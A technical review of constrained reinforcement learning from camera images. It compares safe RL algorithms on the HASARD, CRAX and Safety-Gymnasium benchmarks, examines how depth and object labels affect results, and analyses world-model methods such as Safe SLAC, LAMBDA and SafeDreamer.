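HASARD attributes the drop in Remedy Rush to how the agent learns in the dark. An agent that starts training at the third level rarely discovers the night-vision goggles, so it learns to move only while the lights are on. PPO faces the same darkness, but it can collect items without having to avoid the harmful ones.

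To see whether easier levels could teach the missing skill, HASARD's designers trained PPOPID for 100 million steps on each level in turn. They compared it with an agent that spent all 300 million steps on the third level. Both then faced the third level:

| Task | Direct: reward | Direct: cost | In stages: reward | In stages: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy Rush | 6.65 | 3.89 | 18.82 | 4.90 |
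| Collateral Damage | 11.46 | 5.29 | 15.32 | 5.22 |

In Remedy Rush, the agent trained in stages learned on an easier level to look for the goggles, and it kept doing so on the harder one. It earned nearly three times as much reward as the agent trained directly on the harder level, for the same number of steps. In Collateral Damage, training in stages raised the reward by about a third, and HASARD attributes the lower score of direct training to excessive caution about firing.

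In the main experiment, PPOPID trained directly on the third level for 500 million steps. In Collateral Damage it reached 14.51, almost as much as the staged agent reached in 300 million, so training in stages may have mainly saved time there. In Remedy Rush the longer direct run reached only 13.51, still well short of the staged agent's 18.82, which is consistent with the agent lacking a skill and not just practice.

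HASARD uses these two tasks because PPOPID's scores differed greatly between levels, so other tasks may benefit less. Tomilin and colleagues tried training in stages in CRAX, again from state vectors, with mixed results. Staged training raised rewards in Walker Pathway and Humanoid Height, helped every method except PPOPID in Reacher Reach, and made no improvement in Point Goal. Starting from an unconstrained PPO policy and adding the constraint halfway through training helped only in Walker Pathway. In Reacher Reach, every method except FOCOPS ended over budget with this approach.

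### How far can the rankings be trusted?

The methods ranked differently in CRAX's tests from state vectors. Tomilin and colleagues call P3O and FOCOPS the strongest because they had the highest reward among the safe methods in eight and six, respectively, of the 24 task-level combinations. PPOPID, the best method in HASARD, came first in only one.

Some of those wins mean little. One of P3O's eight wins was at the hardest level of Spider Lift, where it earned a reward of 0.1 and the other safe methods earned zero. FOCOPS's six wins were all in navigation and reaching. The walking robots it trained hardly moved, and at the first level of Spider Lift it earned 0.4 while P3O earned 16.6. That result still counts towards FOCOPS's 83% safety record because its cost was 1.6.

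The ranking also depends on settings unrelated to safety. Lowering PPO's clip *ε* from 0.3 to 0.1, which greatly helped PPOLag in Point Push, also raised the rewards of PPOPID and P3O there, from 31 and 34 to 81 and 82. FOCOPS, which doesn't use the clip, never got above about 71 under any setting Tomilin and colleagues tested, so it led in this task because the default clip was poor for the other three. In Reacher Reach, the same change raised P3O's reward from 28.9 to 116.4, slightly above that of FOCOPS at its default settings. The HASARD results use the training software's default PPO settings, so better tuning could change the ranking there too.

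PPOPID's advantage over PPOLag disappears in CRAX. PPOPID earned more reward in 11 of the 24 cases and PPOLag in 12, with one tie. As in HASARD, PPOPID's overruns were small. It exceeded the cost limit in five cases, never by more than 6%. But in the 12 cases with walking robots, its final cost was between 1.6 and 14.7, far below the limit of 25. In every first-level task where either algorithm violated the constraint during training, PPOPID violated it less. PPOLag ended slightly over the limit in most of HASARD but only once in CRAX. At the second level of Point Goal, its final cost was only 7.3, and it earned a third less reward than PPOPID.

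Results for P3O conflict too. In OmniSafe's *Case Study*, which trained four methods on four tasks for ten million steps, P3O earned slightly less reward than PPOLag, and its violations fluctuated less. In HASARD, it earned more reward than PPOLag in all 18 cases. In every first-level CRAX task with violations except Point Circle, it violated the constraint more during training than the three other methods compared. The low starting value of its penalty could explain that, and a different schedule might produce the steadier behaviour seen in OmniSafe's tests.

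Random variation between runs makes small differences between methods unreliable. Tomilin and colleagues ran every method 20 times on each first-level task to see how many runs a fair comparison needs. If HASARD's five-run results vary as much as CRAX's did with five runs, by about 22% either way, PPOPID's true result in Remedy Rush, reported as 38.19, could be anywhere from about 30 to 47, a range that includes the results for PPOLag and P3O. Image-based results may vary more, since CRAX's intervals widened when agents trained from pixels.

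Results from only a few runs can also look more certain than they are. In Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to agree. In the hardest tasks, the interval remained around 30% even with 20 runs, since some runs never learned a useful policy.

Large differences remain credible despite these doubts. The gap between PPO's 52 harmful items and PPOPID's five can't be chance from using only five seeds, and neither can P3O's repeated overruns in Precipice Plunge. PPOPID's 18 wins over PPOLag are stronger evidence together than any one win alone. But all 18 results share one set of training settings, and a badly chosen step size for PPOLag's multiplier could have produced the same pattern. CRAX's image runs can't rule this out, because they included PPOLag but not PPOPID.

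## How much do depth and object labels add to RGB images?

HASARD's agents had to infer what objects were and how far away they were from RGB images alone. A simulator can supply either kind of information directly, as an object label or a depth value for every pixel. In the few experiments that add one of these, the reward usually goes up. But no published experiment appears to compare the cost of RGB and RGB-D agents under a constrained algorithm, so it is unclear how much depth helps an agent stay within its cost limit.

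### From a depth pixel to a point in space

The designer adds depth to a colour image as a fourth channel, alongside red, green and blue. This increases a 160 × 120 frame from 57,600 numbers to 76,800. Only the first layer of the network changes. It slides small filters over the image, and each filter needs extra weights for the new channel, so an 8 × 8 filter grows from 192 weights to 256.

The depth at a pixel is enough to place that pixel in space. For a simple pinhole camera, the position is

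$$X=\frac{(u-c_x)\,Z}{f},\qquad Y=\frac{(v-c_y)\,Z}{f}$$

where *u* and *v* are the pixel's column and row, (*c<sub>x</sub>*, *c<sub>y</sub>*) is the centre of the image, *Z* is the depth measured straight ahead, and *f* is the focal length in pixels. *X* is the distance to the right of the camera's axis and *Y* the distance below it.

With HASARD's 90-degree view across 160 pixels, *f* is 80. A pixel at column 120 and row 90 is 40 pixels right of the image centre (80, 60) and 30 pixels below it. If its depth is 2 metres, the point lies 40 × 2/80 = 1 metre to the right and 30 × 2/80 = 0.75 metres down. If the camera is level and 0.75 metres above the floor, this point is on the floor. The same calculation for both edges of an obstacle gives its width, which distinguishes a small obstacle nearby from a large one farther away.

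A policy network learns to use the depth values in whatever way improves its results, rather than applying this formula. HASARD's depth values couldn't be put into the formula directly, because they run from 0 for the closest surface to 255 for the farthest, with no scale in metres.

### Which costs depend on distance and which on identity

Depth should help most with collisions and falls. In Precipice Plunge, only falls of more than 96 units incur a cost. According to HASARD's table of settings, each row of pillars at the second level is 128 units below the last, and each pillar's height varies by up to 50 units either way. From a pillar of average height, the next pillar could be 78 units down, which incurs no cost, or 178 units down, which incurs a cost of 8.2. With colour alone, the agent has to judge that difference from how the pillars look, in a cave that gets darker towards the bottom.

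In Remedy Rush, the cost depends on what an item is. The agent can't tell from exact distances alone whether to avoid a medikit or a box of shells, although their outlines in a depth map might help a little.

Other tasks need both kinds of information. In Collateral Damage, the agent needs to know which units are neutral and how close they are to the blast. In Detonator's Dilemma, the neutral creatures start with 10 to 100 health points, depending on their type. An explosion may therefore kill one creature but only wound another beside it, and wounding adds no cost.

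### HASARD's tests of depth and labels

Tomilin and colleagues added the simulator's depth map to the RGB frame at the second level of Precipice Plunge, and the reward rose by 34%. But they used unconstrained PPO and don't report constraint costs for the comparison, so the test doesn't show that depth improves constraint satisfaction.

The reward in this task is 0.05 for each unit of height the agent descends. The agent with depth therefore descended about a third farther, though it may have taken more or less fall damage. Maps of the agents' routes at the first level show PPO leaping straight to the bottom, while PPOPID follows the winding path down. If PPO also leapt down at the second level, depth probably helped it find the next drop rather than a gentle landing.

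Tomilin and colleagues tested object labels with PPOPID, a constrained learner, at the second level of Armament Burden. They replaced each frame with one in which every kind of object had its own fixed colour, using 14 labels that included seven types of weapon and four types of obstacle. The reward rose by 21% at a similar cost. One would expect the cost to stay similar because PPOPID's multiplier steers it towards the budget whatever the input, so better perception shows up as extra reward.

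The choice of algorithm may matter more than the labels. In HASARD's main results, PPOPID earned a reward of 5.50 at this level, so a 21% gain would bring it to about 6.7. PPOCost earned more than that from ordinary RGB frames, at a far lower cost. PPOPID earned 8.99 at the first level, so perfect labels would recover only about a third of the reward it lost when the task got harder. Much of the remaining loss could come from terrain that hides the weapons, since labels can't reveal objects that are out of sight.

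Both results come from one task, which Tomilin and colleagues chose because they expected depth and labels to matter there. The differences could also be partly random. If these results were as uncertain as CRAX's five-run averages, the ranges with and without labels would overlap heavily, and those with and without depth would overlap slightly. The labels were also exact, whereas a robot would have to get them from a segmentation network, which labels each pixel and sometimes makes mistakes.

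A direct test of depth would not need a new benchmark, because the Safety-Gymnasium vision tasks that Ji and colleagues built accept either input.

### Following a river with a water mask

In *Vision-driven UAV River Following*, Wang and Mahmoudian (2024) tested a range of constrained algorithms on a simulated drone. They added a simple label to each RGB image, a mask that marks which pixels show water. The drone is a camera tilted 20 degrees downward that moves without flight physics. It earns up to 10 points for following the whole river. Any violation ends the episode. Hitting a bridge or leaving the permitted space above the river incurs a cost of 1, and milder failures, such as idling or turning too far from the river's direction, incur a cost of 0.2.

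An encoder compresses the 128 × 128 picture and its mask, 65,536 numbers in all, into 16 numbers, which the policy receives instead of the image. Wang and Mahmoudian chose 16 because reconstructions from 32 or 64 numbers were not noticeably better. They trained the encoder on 2,000 images from the medium level before training any policy.

They tested only how the mask affects the encoding. Some images reconstructed from RGB alone had lost the river, while those reconstructed with the mask kept it. They also calculated the relative entropy between the encodings and concluded that RGB with the mask carries the most information. That conclusion is doubtful, because relative entropy measures how much two distributions differ, not necessarily which is more informative. They didn't train a policy on RGB alone for comparison, so the mask's effect on reward and cost is unknown.

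With this encoding, they compared PPO with nine constrained algorithms. OnCRPO switches between raising reward and cutting cost, depending on whether the policy is violating its constraint. DDPGLag, TD3Lag and SACLag add a Lagrange multiplier to algorithms that reuse old experience, and SafeLOOP and CCEPETS plan ahead with a learned model. Each algorithm trained for 200,000 steps on the medium level with three random seeds, then flew 60 test episodes at each level. The table gives average reward and average cost per episode:

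| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.19 / 0.09 | 5.22 / 0.74 | 1.34 / 0.84 |
| PPOLag | 5.86 / 0.32 | 3.81 / 0.79 | 0.96 / 0.65 |
| FOCOPS | 7.83 / 0.15 | 6.30 / 0.49 | 2.05 / 0.79 |
| P3O | 6.23 / 0.37 | 3.14 / 0.67 | 0.85 / 0.65 |
| OnCRPO | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.10 / 0.29 | 0.15 / 0.36 |
| DDPGLag | 1.75 / 0.78 | 0.73 / 0.83 | 0.44 / 0.80 |
| TD3Lag | 0.14 / 0.55 | 0.13 / 0.69 | 0.10 / 0.48 |
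| SACLag | 0.06 / 0.20 | 0.02 / 0.27 | 0.04 / 0.27 |
| SafeLOOP | 0.12 / 0.87 | 0.12 / 0.92 | 0.15 / 0.84 |
| CCEPETS | 0.08 / 0.79 | 0.05 / 0.79 | 0.08 / 0.69 |

FOCOPS did best overall. During training, it was the only method to beat PPO on both measures, with 1.4 times PPO's reward and 65% of its violation rate. It also beat PPO on both measures in the medium and hard tests. But its average cost of 0.49 on the medium level means that at least 36% of its episodes there ended in one of the severe failures.

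On the easy level, however, PPO had both the highest reward and the lowest cost. This is probably because every violation ends the episode, so a drone that crashes also stops collecting reward. The task therefore separates safe methods from unsafe ones less clearly than a task in which the agent can gain reward from a violation and continue.

SACLag had the lowest cost on the other two levels but earned almost no reward. On the easy level, its cost was 0.20 in every episode, so each ended in a mild failure. Most of the weak methods may just have needed more training, since 200,000 steps is far fewer than HASARD's 500 million.

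### Depth against colour in other kinds of robot learning

Robot studies outside constrained reinforcement learning give indirect evidence that depth helps. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, used a language model that writes and revises control programs for a robot. They compared sessions with RGB-D and with RGB alone on three simulated manipulation tasks, one of them at two training budgets. RGB-D scored higher in all four pairs, by 17.3 points out of 100 on average:

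| Task | Practice episodes | RGB-D | RGB alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making toast | 16 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Making toast | 32 | 31.7 | 7.8 |
| Hanging mugs | 16 | 36.9 | 13.9 |
| Sweeping blocks | 16 | 53.3 | 33.3 |

The toast programs show where the difference came from. The program with depth measured the toaster's slots in three dimensions and rejected implausible measurements, such as a slot less than 9 centimetres long. The RGB-only program relied on fixed values, including the height to which the robot should press the lever. It failed at the lever in 36 of 45 test episodes.

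This study does not test constrained reinforcement learning, because it trains no policy network and has no cost budget. The RGB-only sessions also lost the geometric software tools that depend on depth, so the 17.3-point difference reflects the loss of those tools as well as the loss of the sensor.

*Habitat* (2019), an older navigation study, comes closer to measuring safety because it counted collisions. Simulated robots with depth had the fewest, those with RGB had more, and those with no vision had by far the most. Depth alone also gave a better navigation score than RGB-D, even after 800 million training steps, so adding a channel doesn't always help. Colour may have given the network more irrelevant detail to learn to ignore.

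Better depth perception may also reduce false alarms rather than collisions. In *Dear LLaVA, Please Drive* (2026), a navigation model using RGB often mistook shadows for obstacles, while a model using depth instead did not. Under a cost budget, such mistakes would mostly lower the reward, because the robot would avoid safe ground.

### Why simulated depth flatters a method

*Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026) measured the errors that a simulator's exact depth leaves out, for two cameras used with a robot arm. The wrist camera has a rated range of 7 to 50 centimetres. Its noise grew about sixteenfold, from 0.17 millimetres at a distance of 12.5 centimetres to 2.71 millimetres at 62.5 centimetres. At the arm's typical working distance, the wrist camera would return no depth for 16.4% of pixels. The external camera would miss only 2.1% but have about fifteen times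 the wrist camera's noise.

A few millimetres of noise hardly matter when a wheeled robot steers round a pillar, but failing to detect a glass wall can lead to a collision. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) describes two trials in which the camera of a four-legged Spot robot failed to register a glass office wall. The navigation software planned a path through the glass, and Spot's own collision detection didn't react. An operator had to stop the robot both times.

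Glass can leave a gap in the depth map or produce a believable wrong value. *When Depth Lies* (2026) explains that the camera may report the distance to a surface behind a transparent object. If a glass wall is 1 metre away and the room behind it is 6 metres deep, the depth channel may show open space where the robot is about to hit the glass. Reflective floors can cause the opposite error and fill a robot's map with obstacles that don't exist, according to *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026).

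The way software stores missing pixels also matters. Some systems record them as zero, which means the closest possible surface on HASARD's scale, so a policy trained on that scale might brake whenever pixels are missing. If the software instead gave missing pixels the largest value, a glass wall could look like a clear path.

A policy trained with depth can also come to depend on it so heavily that, without it, the policy does worse than one trained on RGB alone. *Depth Helps* (2024) compared an RGB-D policy with an RGB policy in real-robot tests. With depth available, the RGB-D policy stacked a block in 53% of trials, against 20% for the RGB policy. Without depth, the RGB-D policy's success rate fell to 7%, and it also did worse than the RGB policy on the other three tasks.

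One remedy is to include missing depth in training. In *Cross-Modal Reinforcement Learning for Navigation with Degraded Depth Measurements*, Sawant, Zanatta and colleagues (2026) removed square patches covering up to half of each depth image and trained an encoder to restore them with the help of a greyscale image. They report that a drone using this encoder navigated reliably with badly degraded depth in simulation and in real flight. In training, they gave collisions a fixed penalty in the reward and set no cost budget. They also placed the patches at random, whereas real gaps tend to fall on particular surfaces such as glass, where the greyscale image may mostly show what is behind the pane.

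## Can a learned latent state or world model supply what the camera does not show?

A depth camera measures only the surfaces in its view, so it misses anything behind the robot or behind a wall. A learned latent state can retain what earlier frames showed of those areas. It can also include a guess about areas that no frame has shown, based on how such arenas usually look, but the robot can't check that guess without looking. Safe SLAC uses its latent state only as input to the policy and critics, whereas LAMBDA and SafeDreamer also use their learned models to simulate the outcomes of possible actions.

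### What the model has to predict

The training data are stored sequences of images, actions, rewards and costs. At each step, the model updates its latent state, *z*, from the previous state, the last action and the new image. It then has to reproduce the image, the reward and the cost from *z*. In Safe SLAC, *z* consists of 232 numbers, compared with 12,288 in a frame, so the model can't keep everything. Hogewind and colleagues train it to minimise

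$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t -\log p(o_{t+1}\mid z_{t+1})-\log p(r_{t+1}\mid z_{t+1})-\log p(c_{t+1}\mid z_{t+1})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p\big)\right]$$

The first three terms are large when the model gave a low probability to the image, reward or cost that occurred. In the last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, measures how far apart two estimates of the next latent state are, and is zero when they agree. The estimate *q* uses the new image, while *p* uses only the previous state and the action. Reducing the divergence teaches the model to predict what the next image will show.

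The cost term favors latent states that retain information about hazards no longer in view. Suppose two histories end in the same image, but in one of them a hazard lies just outside the frame and the robot is about to enter it. If both histories produce the same *z*, the model must predict the same cost probability for both. When the two cases are equally common, its best prediction is a 50% chance of a cost, for a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.69, each time. If *z* differs, the loss can fall almost to zero.

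That incentive weakens when hazards are rare. If the hazard is present in only 2% of cases, always predicting 2% gives an average loss of about 0.10, so remembering the hazard reduces the loss by much less. LAMBDA counters this by giving unsafe steps extra weight in the cost term. Huang and colleagues found that extra weight could also reduce SafeDreamer's costs faster.

The length of the training sequences also affects how long a model learns to retain information. Safe SLAC trains on ten observations at a time, two simulator steps apart, so its loss never directly encourages retaining information for more than about 20 steps. LAMBDA's sequences cover about 100 steps. Either model may still retain information for longer, because it keeps updating *z* throughout an episode.

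Predicting the cost doesn't seem to be enough by itself. When Huang and colleagues removed the image term from SafeDreamer's loss on PointGoal1, the reward rose more slowly and the cost did not fall. They suggest that a model that reconstructs the scene more precisely also predicts costs more accurately. R2-Dreamer, however, did well on tasks with small but critical objects without reconstructing images. Both results could hold, because the SafeDreamer test removed the image term without replacing it. In another test, a larger latent state lowered SafeDreamer's cost on the more crowded PointGoal2.

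### Safe SLAC: a better input for the policy

Safe SLAC's critics learn from stored real experience, as in many model-free methods, but they read *z* instead of the image. The safety critic, *Q<sup>c</sup>*, learns by comparing its prediction at one step with its prediction at the next:

$$L=\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(Q^c(z_t,a_t)-\big(c_t+\gamma\,Q^c(z_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

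The discount factor *γ* is 0.995. Suppose the critic predicts a future cost of 10 now and 12 at the next step, and the current step has zero cost. Training then moves the first prediction towards 0.995 × 12 = 11.94. Over many sequences, these updates raise the predicted cost at the turn that led into a hazard.

A second critic, *Q<sup>r</sup>*, predicts reward in the same way, and the policy solves

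$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[Q^r(z,a)-\lambda\,Q^c(z,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid z)\right]$$

The last term rewards varied actions, which keeps the robot exploring. Suppose that driving through a hazard has a predicted reward of 8 and a predicted cost of 10, while going around it has a predicted reward of 7 and no cost. With a multiplier *λ* of 0.05, driving through scores 7.5 and going around scores 7, so the robot drives through. With a multiplier of 0.2, driving through scores 6, so the robot goes around. Safe SLAC adjusts *λ* using real episode costs because the critic's estimates are biased.

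Hogewind and colleagues trained Safe SLAC on the six SG6 tasks with three random seeds and a budget of 25. It finished within budget on every task except DoggoGoal1, where it went slightly over but achieved far more reward than any other method. The paper gives the multiplier's default step size as 2 × 10⁻⁶ in one place and 2 × 10⁻⁴ in another, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the code.

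On PointGoal2, they also tried giving the policy a short run of recent images and actions instead of *z*. Both versions ended up safe, but the one with *z* earned more reward, which suggests the latent state held useful information that the recent frames lacked.

Safe SLAC earned more reward than LAMBDA on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. On PointGoal2, it needed about 40% more steps to match LAMBDA's final reward, then kept improving. LAMBDA's scores come from its own paper, so differences in set-up could account for some of the gap. Training times are more directly comparable because both methods ran on the same hardware. A million steps of PointGoal1 took Safe SLAC 10 hours 14 minutes and LAMBDA 13 hours 20 minutes.

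### LAMBDA: optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

LAMBDA uses the extra time to simulate trajectories with its world model. Its policy learns entirely from these trajectories, each of which lasts 15 steps and starts from a state in the stored data. For every real episode of 1,000 steps, the policy and critics train on 12 million simulated steps.

A policy trained this way can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that a route between two hazards is clear, the policy learns to take it. To guard against this, As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, draw five versions of the model and run the policy in each. The versions differ in their network weights, but all of them are consistent with the data so far. The policy then solves

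$$\max_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta}\ J(\pi,\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{\theta'}\ J_c(\pi,\theta')\le d$$

where *J* and *J<sub>c</sub>* are the total reward and cost that a version of the model predicts, and *θ* and *θ'* are the weights of the versions with the highest predictions.

For example, five versions might predict the following for the same policy, with a budget of 25:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Average | LAMBDA uses |
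|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 10 | 12 | 9 | 14 | 11 | 11.2 | 14 |
| Cost | 18 | 22 | 30 | 20 | 24 | 22.8 | 30 |

LAMBDA uses the cost of 30, so the multiplier rises and the policy becomes more careful. With the average cost, the policy would be within budget and the multiplier would fall. The reward of 14 comes from a different version, in which the policy earns the most reward. This optimism leads the robot to places where the models disagree about the reward, and the data it collects there should reduce the disagreement.

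LAMBDA was within budget on all six tasks, using images from the robot's camera and five random seeds:

| Task | Reward | Cost (budget 25) | Share of PPO's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.8 | 11.2 | 108% |
| PointGoal2 | 13.3 | 9.1 | 90% |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 128% |
| PointPush1 | 0.3 | 21.4 | 20% |
| PointButton1 | 5.4 | 21.7 | 29% |
| DoggoGoal1 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 540% |

Its average share of PPO's reward is 153%, but DoggoGoal1 accounts for most of that, because PPO barely learned to walk there. Without that task the average is 75%. Constrained policy optimisation then has a higher average, 98%, but it exceeded the budget on every task.

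LAMBDA reached these results after one or two million steps, while the model-free methods trained for at least ten million. At the simulator's time scale, a million steps with the small rolling robot is about half an hour of driving. Training was still unsafe in five of the six tasks, where the cost rate was above 0.025, the rate that matches the budget. In PointGoal1 it was 0.034, or about 34,000 unsafe steps in a million.

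In an ablation, As and colleagues replaced the highest predictions with the average of the five models' predictions. LAMBDA generally did better than this version, which failed to learn PointButton1 at all. The ablation changed the estimates of both reward and cost, so it doesn't show how much pessimism about cost contributed to safety.

Hogewind and colleagues object that LAMBDA's pessimism leaves some of the budget unused and so gives up some reward. The table supports them on three tasks, where LAMBDA used less than half the budget. It used at least 85% on the other three, including CarGoal1, so unused budget can't explain much of Safe SLAC's higher reward there. A final cost of 11 against a budget of 25 could also be a sensible margin for a robot whose model might be wrong.

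### What happens when the view is blocked

PointPush1 is the most direct test of whether a latent state can replace a missing view, because the box blocks the camera. LAMBDA failed to learn the task with or without a cost constraint, so the constraint didn't cause the failure. It also incurred a cost of 21.4 per episode while earning almost no reward.

As and colleagues tested whether the blocked view was responsible by making the box partly transparent, so that the goal showed through. LAMBDA then solved the task within budget. They also confirm that the model-free algorithms compared with LAMBDA used Safety Gym's simulated lidar, which passes through objects. These findings make the blocked view the best explanation for LAMBDA's failure. The findings don't show whether the model forgot where things were or never learned how they move, since a transparent box would help with both.

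SafeDreamer learned to push the box from images with almost no safety violations, but it had a second camera facing backwards. It also used the Safety-Gymnasium version of the task, where the box has a gap that the robot can wedge its front into. Huang and colleagues did not separate the effects of the second camera, the box's shape and the better world model.

A robot can also compensate for a narrow view by looking around. As and colleagues noticed that LAMBDA's robot usually turned on the spot until the goal came into view. When they kept the world model but replaced the policy with a short-horizon planner without critics, the robot did much worse. They believe it often failed to find a goal that was out of sight. Turning brings no reward within a short plan unless the goal appears before the plan ends, whereas a critic can learn that turning usually leads to reward later.

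The model may also predict objects that have not yet appeared in the camera images. Given 25 frames and a list of future actions, SafeDreamer's model can generate the next 45 frames. In one example, the predicted frames show crates that were not visible in the first 25, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign of predictive ability. But the simulator places objects at random, so the model can learn that arenas usually contain crates without being able to locate the hidden ones. The robot may then take an unnecessary detour around a crate that isn't there, or hit one that the model failed to predict.

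### SafeDreamer: planning inside the model

SafeDreamer adds a cost predictor and a safety critic to DreamerV3, a general world-model method. It has three variants. OSRP (online safety-reward planning) searches for a safe plan before every action. OSRP-Lag does the same but also uses a Lagrange multiplier and the safety critic to account for costs beyond the end of the plan. BSRP-Lag plans only in the background, by training a policy on simulated trajectories under a Lagrange multiplier. The robot then runs that policy without any search.

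OSRP chooses each action as follows:

1. Update the latent state with the newest image.
2. Draw 500 random sequences of 15 actions.
3. Run each sequence through the world model and predict its rewards and costs.
4. Convert the cost of each sequence to a full episode by dividing it by 15 and multiplying by the episode length. A sequence passes if the result is below the cost limit.
5. If enough sequences pass, rank those by predicted reward. If too few pass, rank all 500 by predicted cost, lowest first.
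6. Take the best sequences, calculate the average and spread of their actions, and draw 500 new sequences from that range.
7. After six rounds, draw a final sequence, carry out its first action and start again.

The conversion in step 4 makes the test very strict. With an episode of 1,000 steps and a limit of 2, a plan passes only if

$$\frac{C_{15}}{15}\times 1000<2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad C_{15}<0.03$$

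where *C*<sub>15</sub> is the total predicted cost of the plan. (This leaves out a small discount on later steps.) A plan that the model expects to enter a hazard for even one step has a cost of 1, more than 30 times too much. A plan with a predicted 0.1% chance of a cost at each step totals 0.015 and passes, while one with a 0.3% chance totals 0.045 and fails. SafeDreamer repeats each action four times, so if the episode length counts decisions instead of simulator steps, the threshold is 0.12. A single expected unsafe step still fails.

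Even the usual budget of 25 would allow only 0.375 unsafe steps in a 15-step plan, so the planner would still reject any plan in which one step is certain to be unsafe. An ordinary Lagrangian policy with that budget could take 25 unsafe steps crossing one hazard and avoid all the others. OSRP can't save unused budget for a later hazard, so it behaves more like a method with a state-wise constraint.

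Huang and colleagues set the cost limit above zero because the model almost never predicts a cost of exactly zero, even where the robot is completely safe. If the limit were zero, every plan would exceed it, and the robot would rank plans only by cost. They could use a limit of zero with state vectors because they calculated the cost from the model's predicted readings with a simple formula instead of using the learned cost predictor, which isn't possible with a predicted image.

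OSRP's main weakness is its short horizon. A plan may be safe for 15 steps and leave the robot moving too fast to avoid a hazard on the sixteenth. OSRP-Lag ranks the passing plans by predicted reward minus *λ* times predicted long-term cost, which includes the safety critic's estimate of the cost after the plan ends. The search is also slow, since choosing one action takes 45,000 predicted steps (six rounds of 500 sequences with 15 steps each). BSRP-Lag avoids this search at deployment.

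No variant was best on every task. On PointButton1, OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag, perhaps because replanning at every decision lets the robot react to moving obstacles. On PointPush1, BSRP-Lag learned to wedge the robot into the box and push the box quickly, which both planners had difficulty discovering among a limited number of short random action sequences. OSRP-Lag was more cautious than OSRP on the crowded PointGoal2.

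### How close to zero is "nearly zero"?

Huang and colleagues write that SafeDreamer is the first algorithm to reach nearly zero cost on Safety-Gymnasium using only images. They tested it on five tasks: PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointButton1, PointPush1 and CarGoal1. After two million training steps, BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA and had a 94.3% lower cost. They present the rewards and costs for the individual tasks as training curves. For two other image-only tasks, they give exact averages:

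| Task | DreamerV3: reward | DreamerV3: cost | SafeDreamer: reward | SafeDreamer: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormulaOne | 32.2 | 56.4 | 25.3 | 0.43 |
| Car-Racing | 775.1 | 580.1 | 763.1 | 0.04 |

FormulaOne provides stronger evidence than Car-Racing about driving from an onboard camera. The camera shows a detailed racetrack from the car's viewpoint, and the car must avoid barriers and fences. SafeDreamer's cost was over 99% lower than DreamerV3's, and its reward was 21% lower. In Car-Racing, the camera looks down on the car from above and the cost counts skids, so the results provide little evidence about hidden hazards. SafeDreamer's reward was less than 2% lower there, probably because skidding doesn't make the car much faster.

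In the MetaDrive simulator, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten tests at an average cost of 2.2. PPO with a penalty in the reward arrived 72% of the time at a cost of 14.1. But training and testing used the same road, and the car had a state vector as well as its camera.

The phrase "nearly zero" fits these averages, though an average of 0.43 could still include an occasional serious crash. Each measurement in the main experiments used ten test episodes, and an accident that happens once in 50 episodes has an 82% chance of not occurring in ten.

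The comparison with LAMBDA and Safe SLAC is somewhat biased in SafeDreamer's favour. Both baselines were designed and tuned for a cost budget of 25, but Huang and colleagues ran them with a limit of 2. They made a few changes to Safe SLAC, such as longer training sequences, but kept most other settings of both methods. Safe SLAC's multiplier had already needed adjusting for one task at the original budget, so better tuning might have reduced its costs. Huang and colleagues attribute Safe SLAC's remaining cost to an inaccurate world model. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't rule out poor settings.

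*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), which introduced a competing method called SPOWL, also found in its tests that SafeDreamer had very few violations but gave up a lot of reward. SafeDreamer failed to learn two tasks with walking robots, Doggo and Ant Goal1, that model-free methods did learn. The Ant failure is mostly due to a software limitation, because SafeDreamer can only store data from episodes longer than 16 steps, and the ant's episodes can end sooner. The Doggo failure is harder to dismiss, since LAMBDA learned a similar task from images in 2022.

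### From a wrong prediction to an unsafe action

A robot with a world model acts on the model's predictions, so an error in the model can cause a driving error. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, traces how this happens. If the latent state loses track of a hazard, the model can predict a clear path, which the planner chooses and the robot follows. The robot can then hit the obstacle even if prediction, planning and control all work correctly.

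The information a latent state loses depends on what the model learned to predict. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in details the robot needs to stay safe. A puddle beside the route to the goal has no effect on the reward, so if the model is trained only to predict reward, the latent state could omit it. Even if the latent state records a hazard's position correctly, that position becomes outdated if the hazard moves while out of view, as the obstacles in PointButton1 do.

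Small errors build up when the model bases each prediction on its previous one. Suppose the robot moves 5 centimetres per predicted step and the model underestimates each turn by 1 degree. After 15 steps, the predicted heading is off by 15 degrees and the predicted position by about 10 centimetres. A plan that appears to clear a hazard by 5 centimetres would take the robot into it. Replanning after every action corrects most of this drift if the new images show where the hazard is, but there may be nothing to correct it if the hazard is out of view.

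Searching for the best plan can make the model's rare errors much more common in the plans chosen. Suppose 200 of OSRP's 500 action sequences cross a hazard, and the model fails to predict the hazard in 1% of them. Those two unsafe sequences pass the cost test, and they probably rank near the top for reward because they take a shortcut. The planner is therefore especially likely to choose them, although they make up only 0.4% of the sequences. OSRP averages the actions of several high-ranking sequences, which dilutes an isolated mistake. Averaging helps less if the model consistently fails to detect one particular hazard, because then every sequence that crosses it passes.

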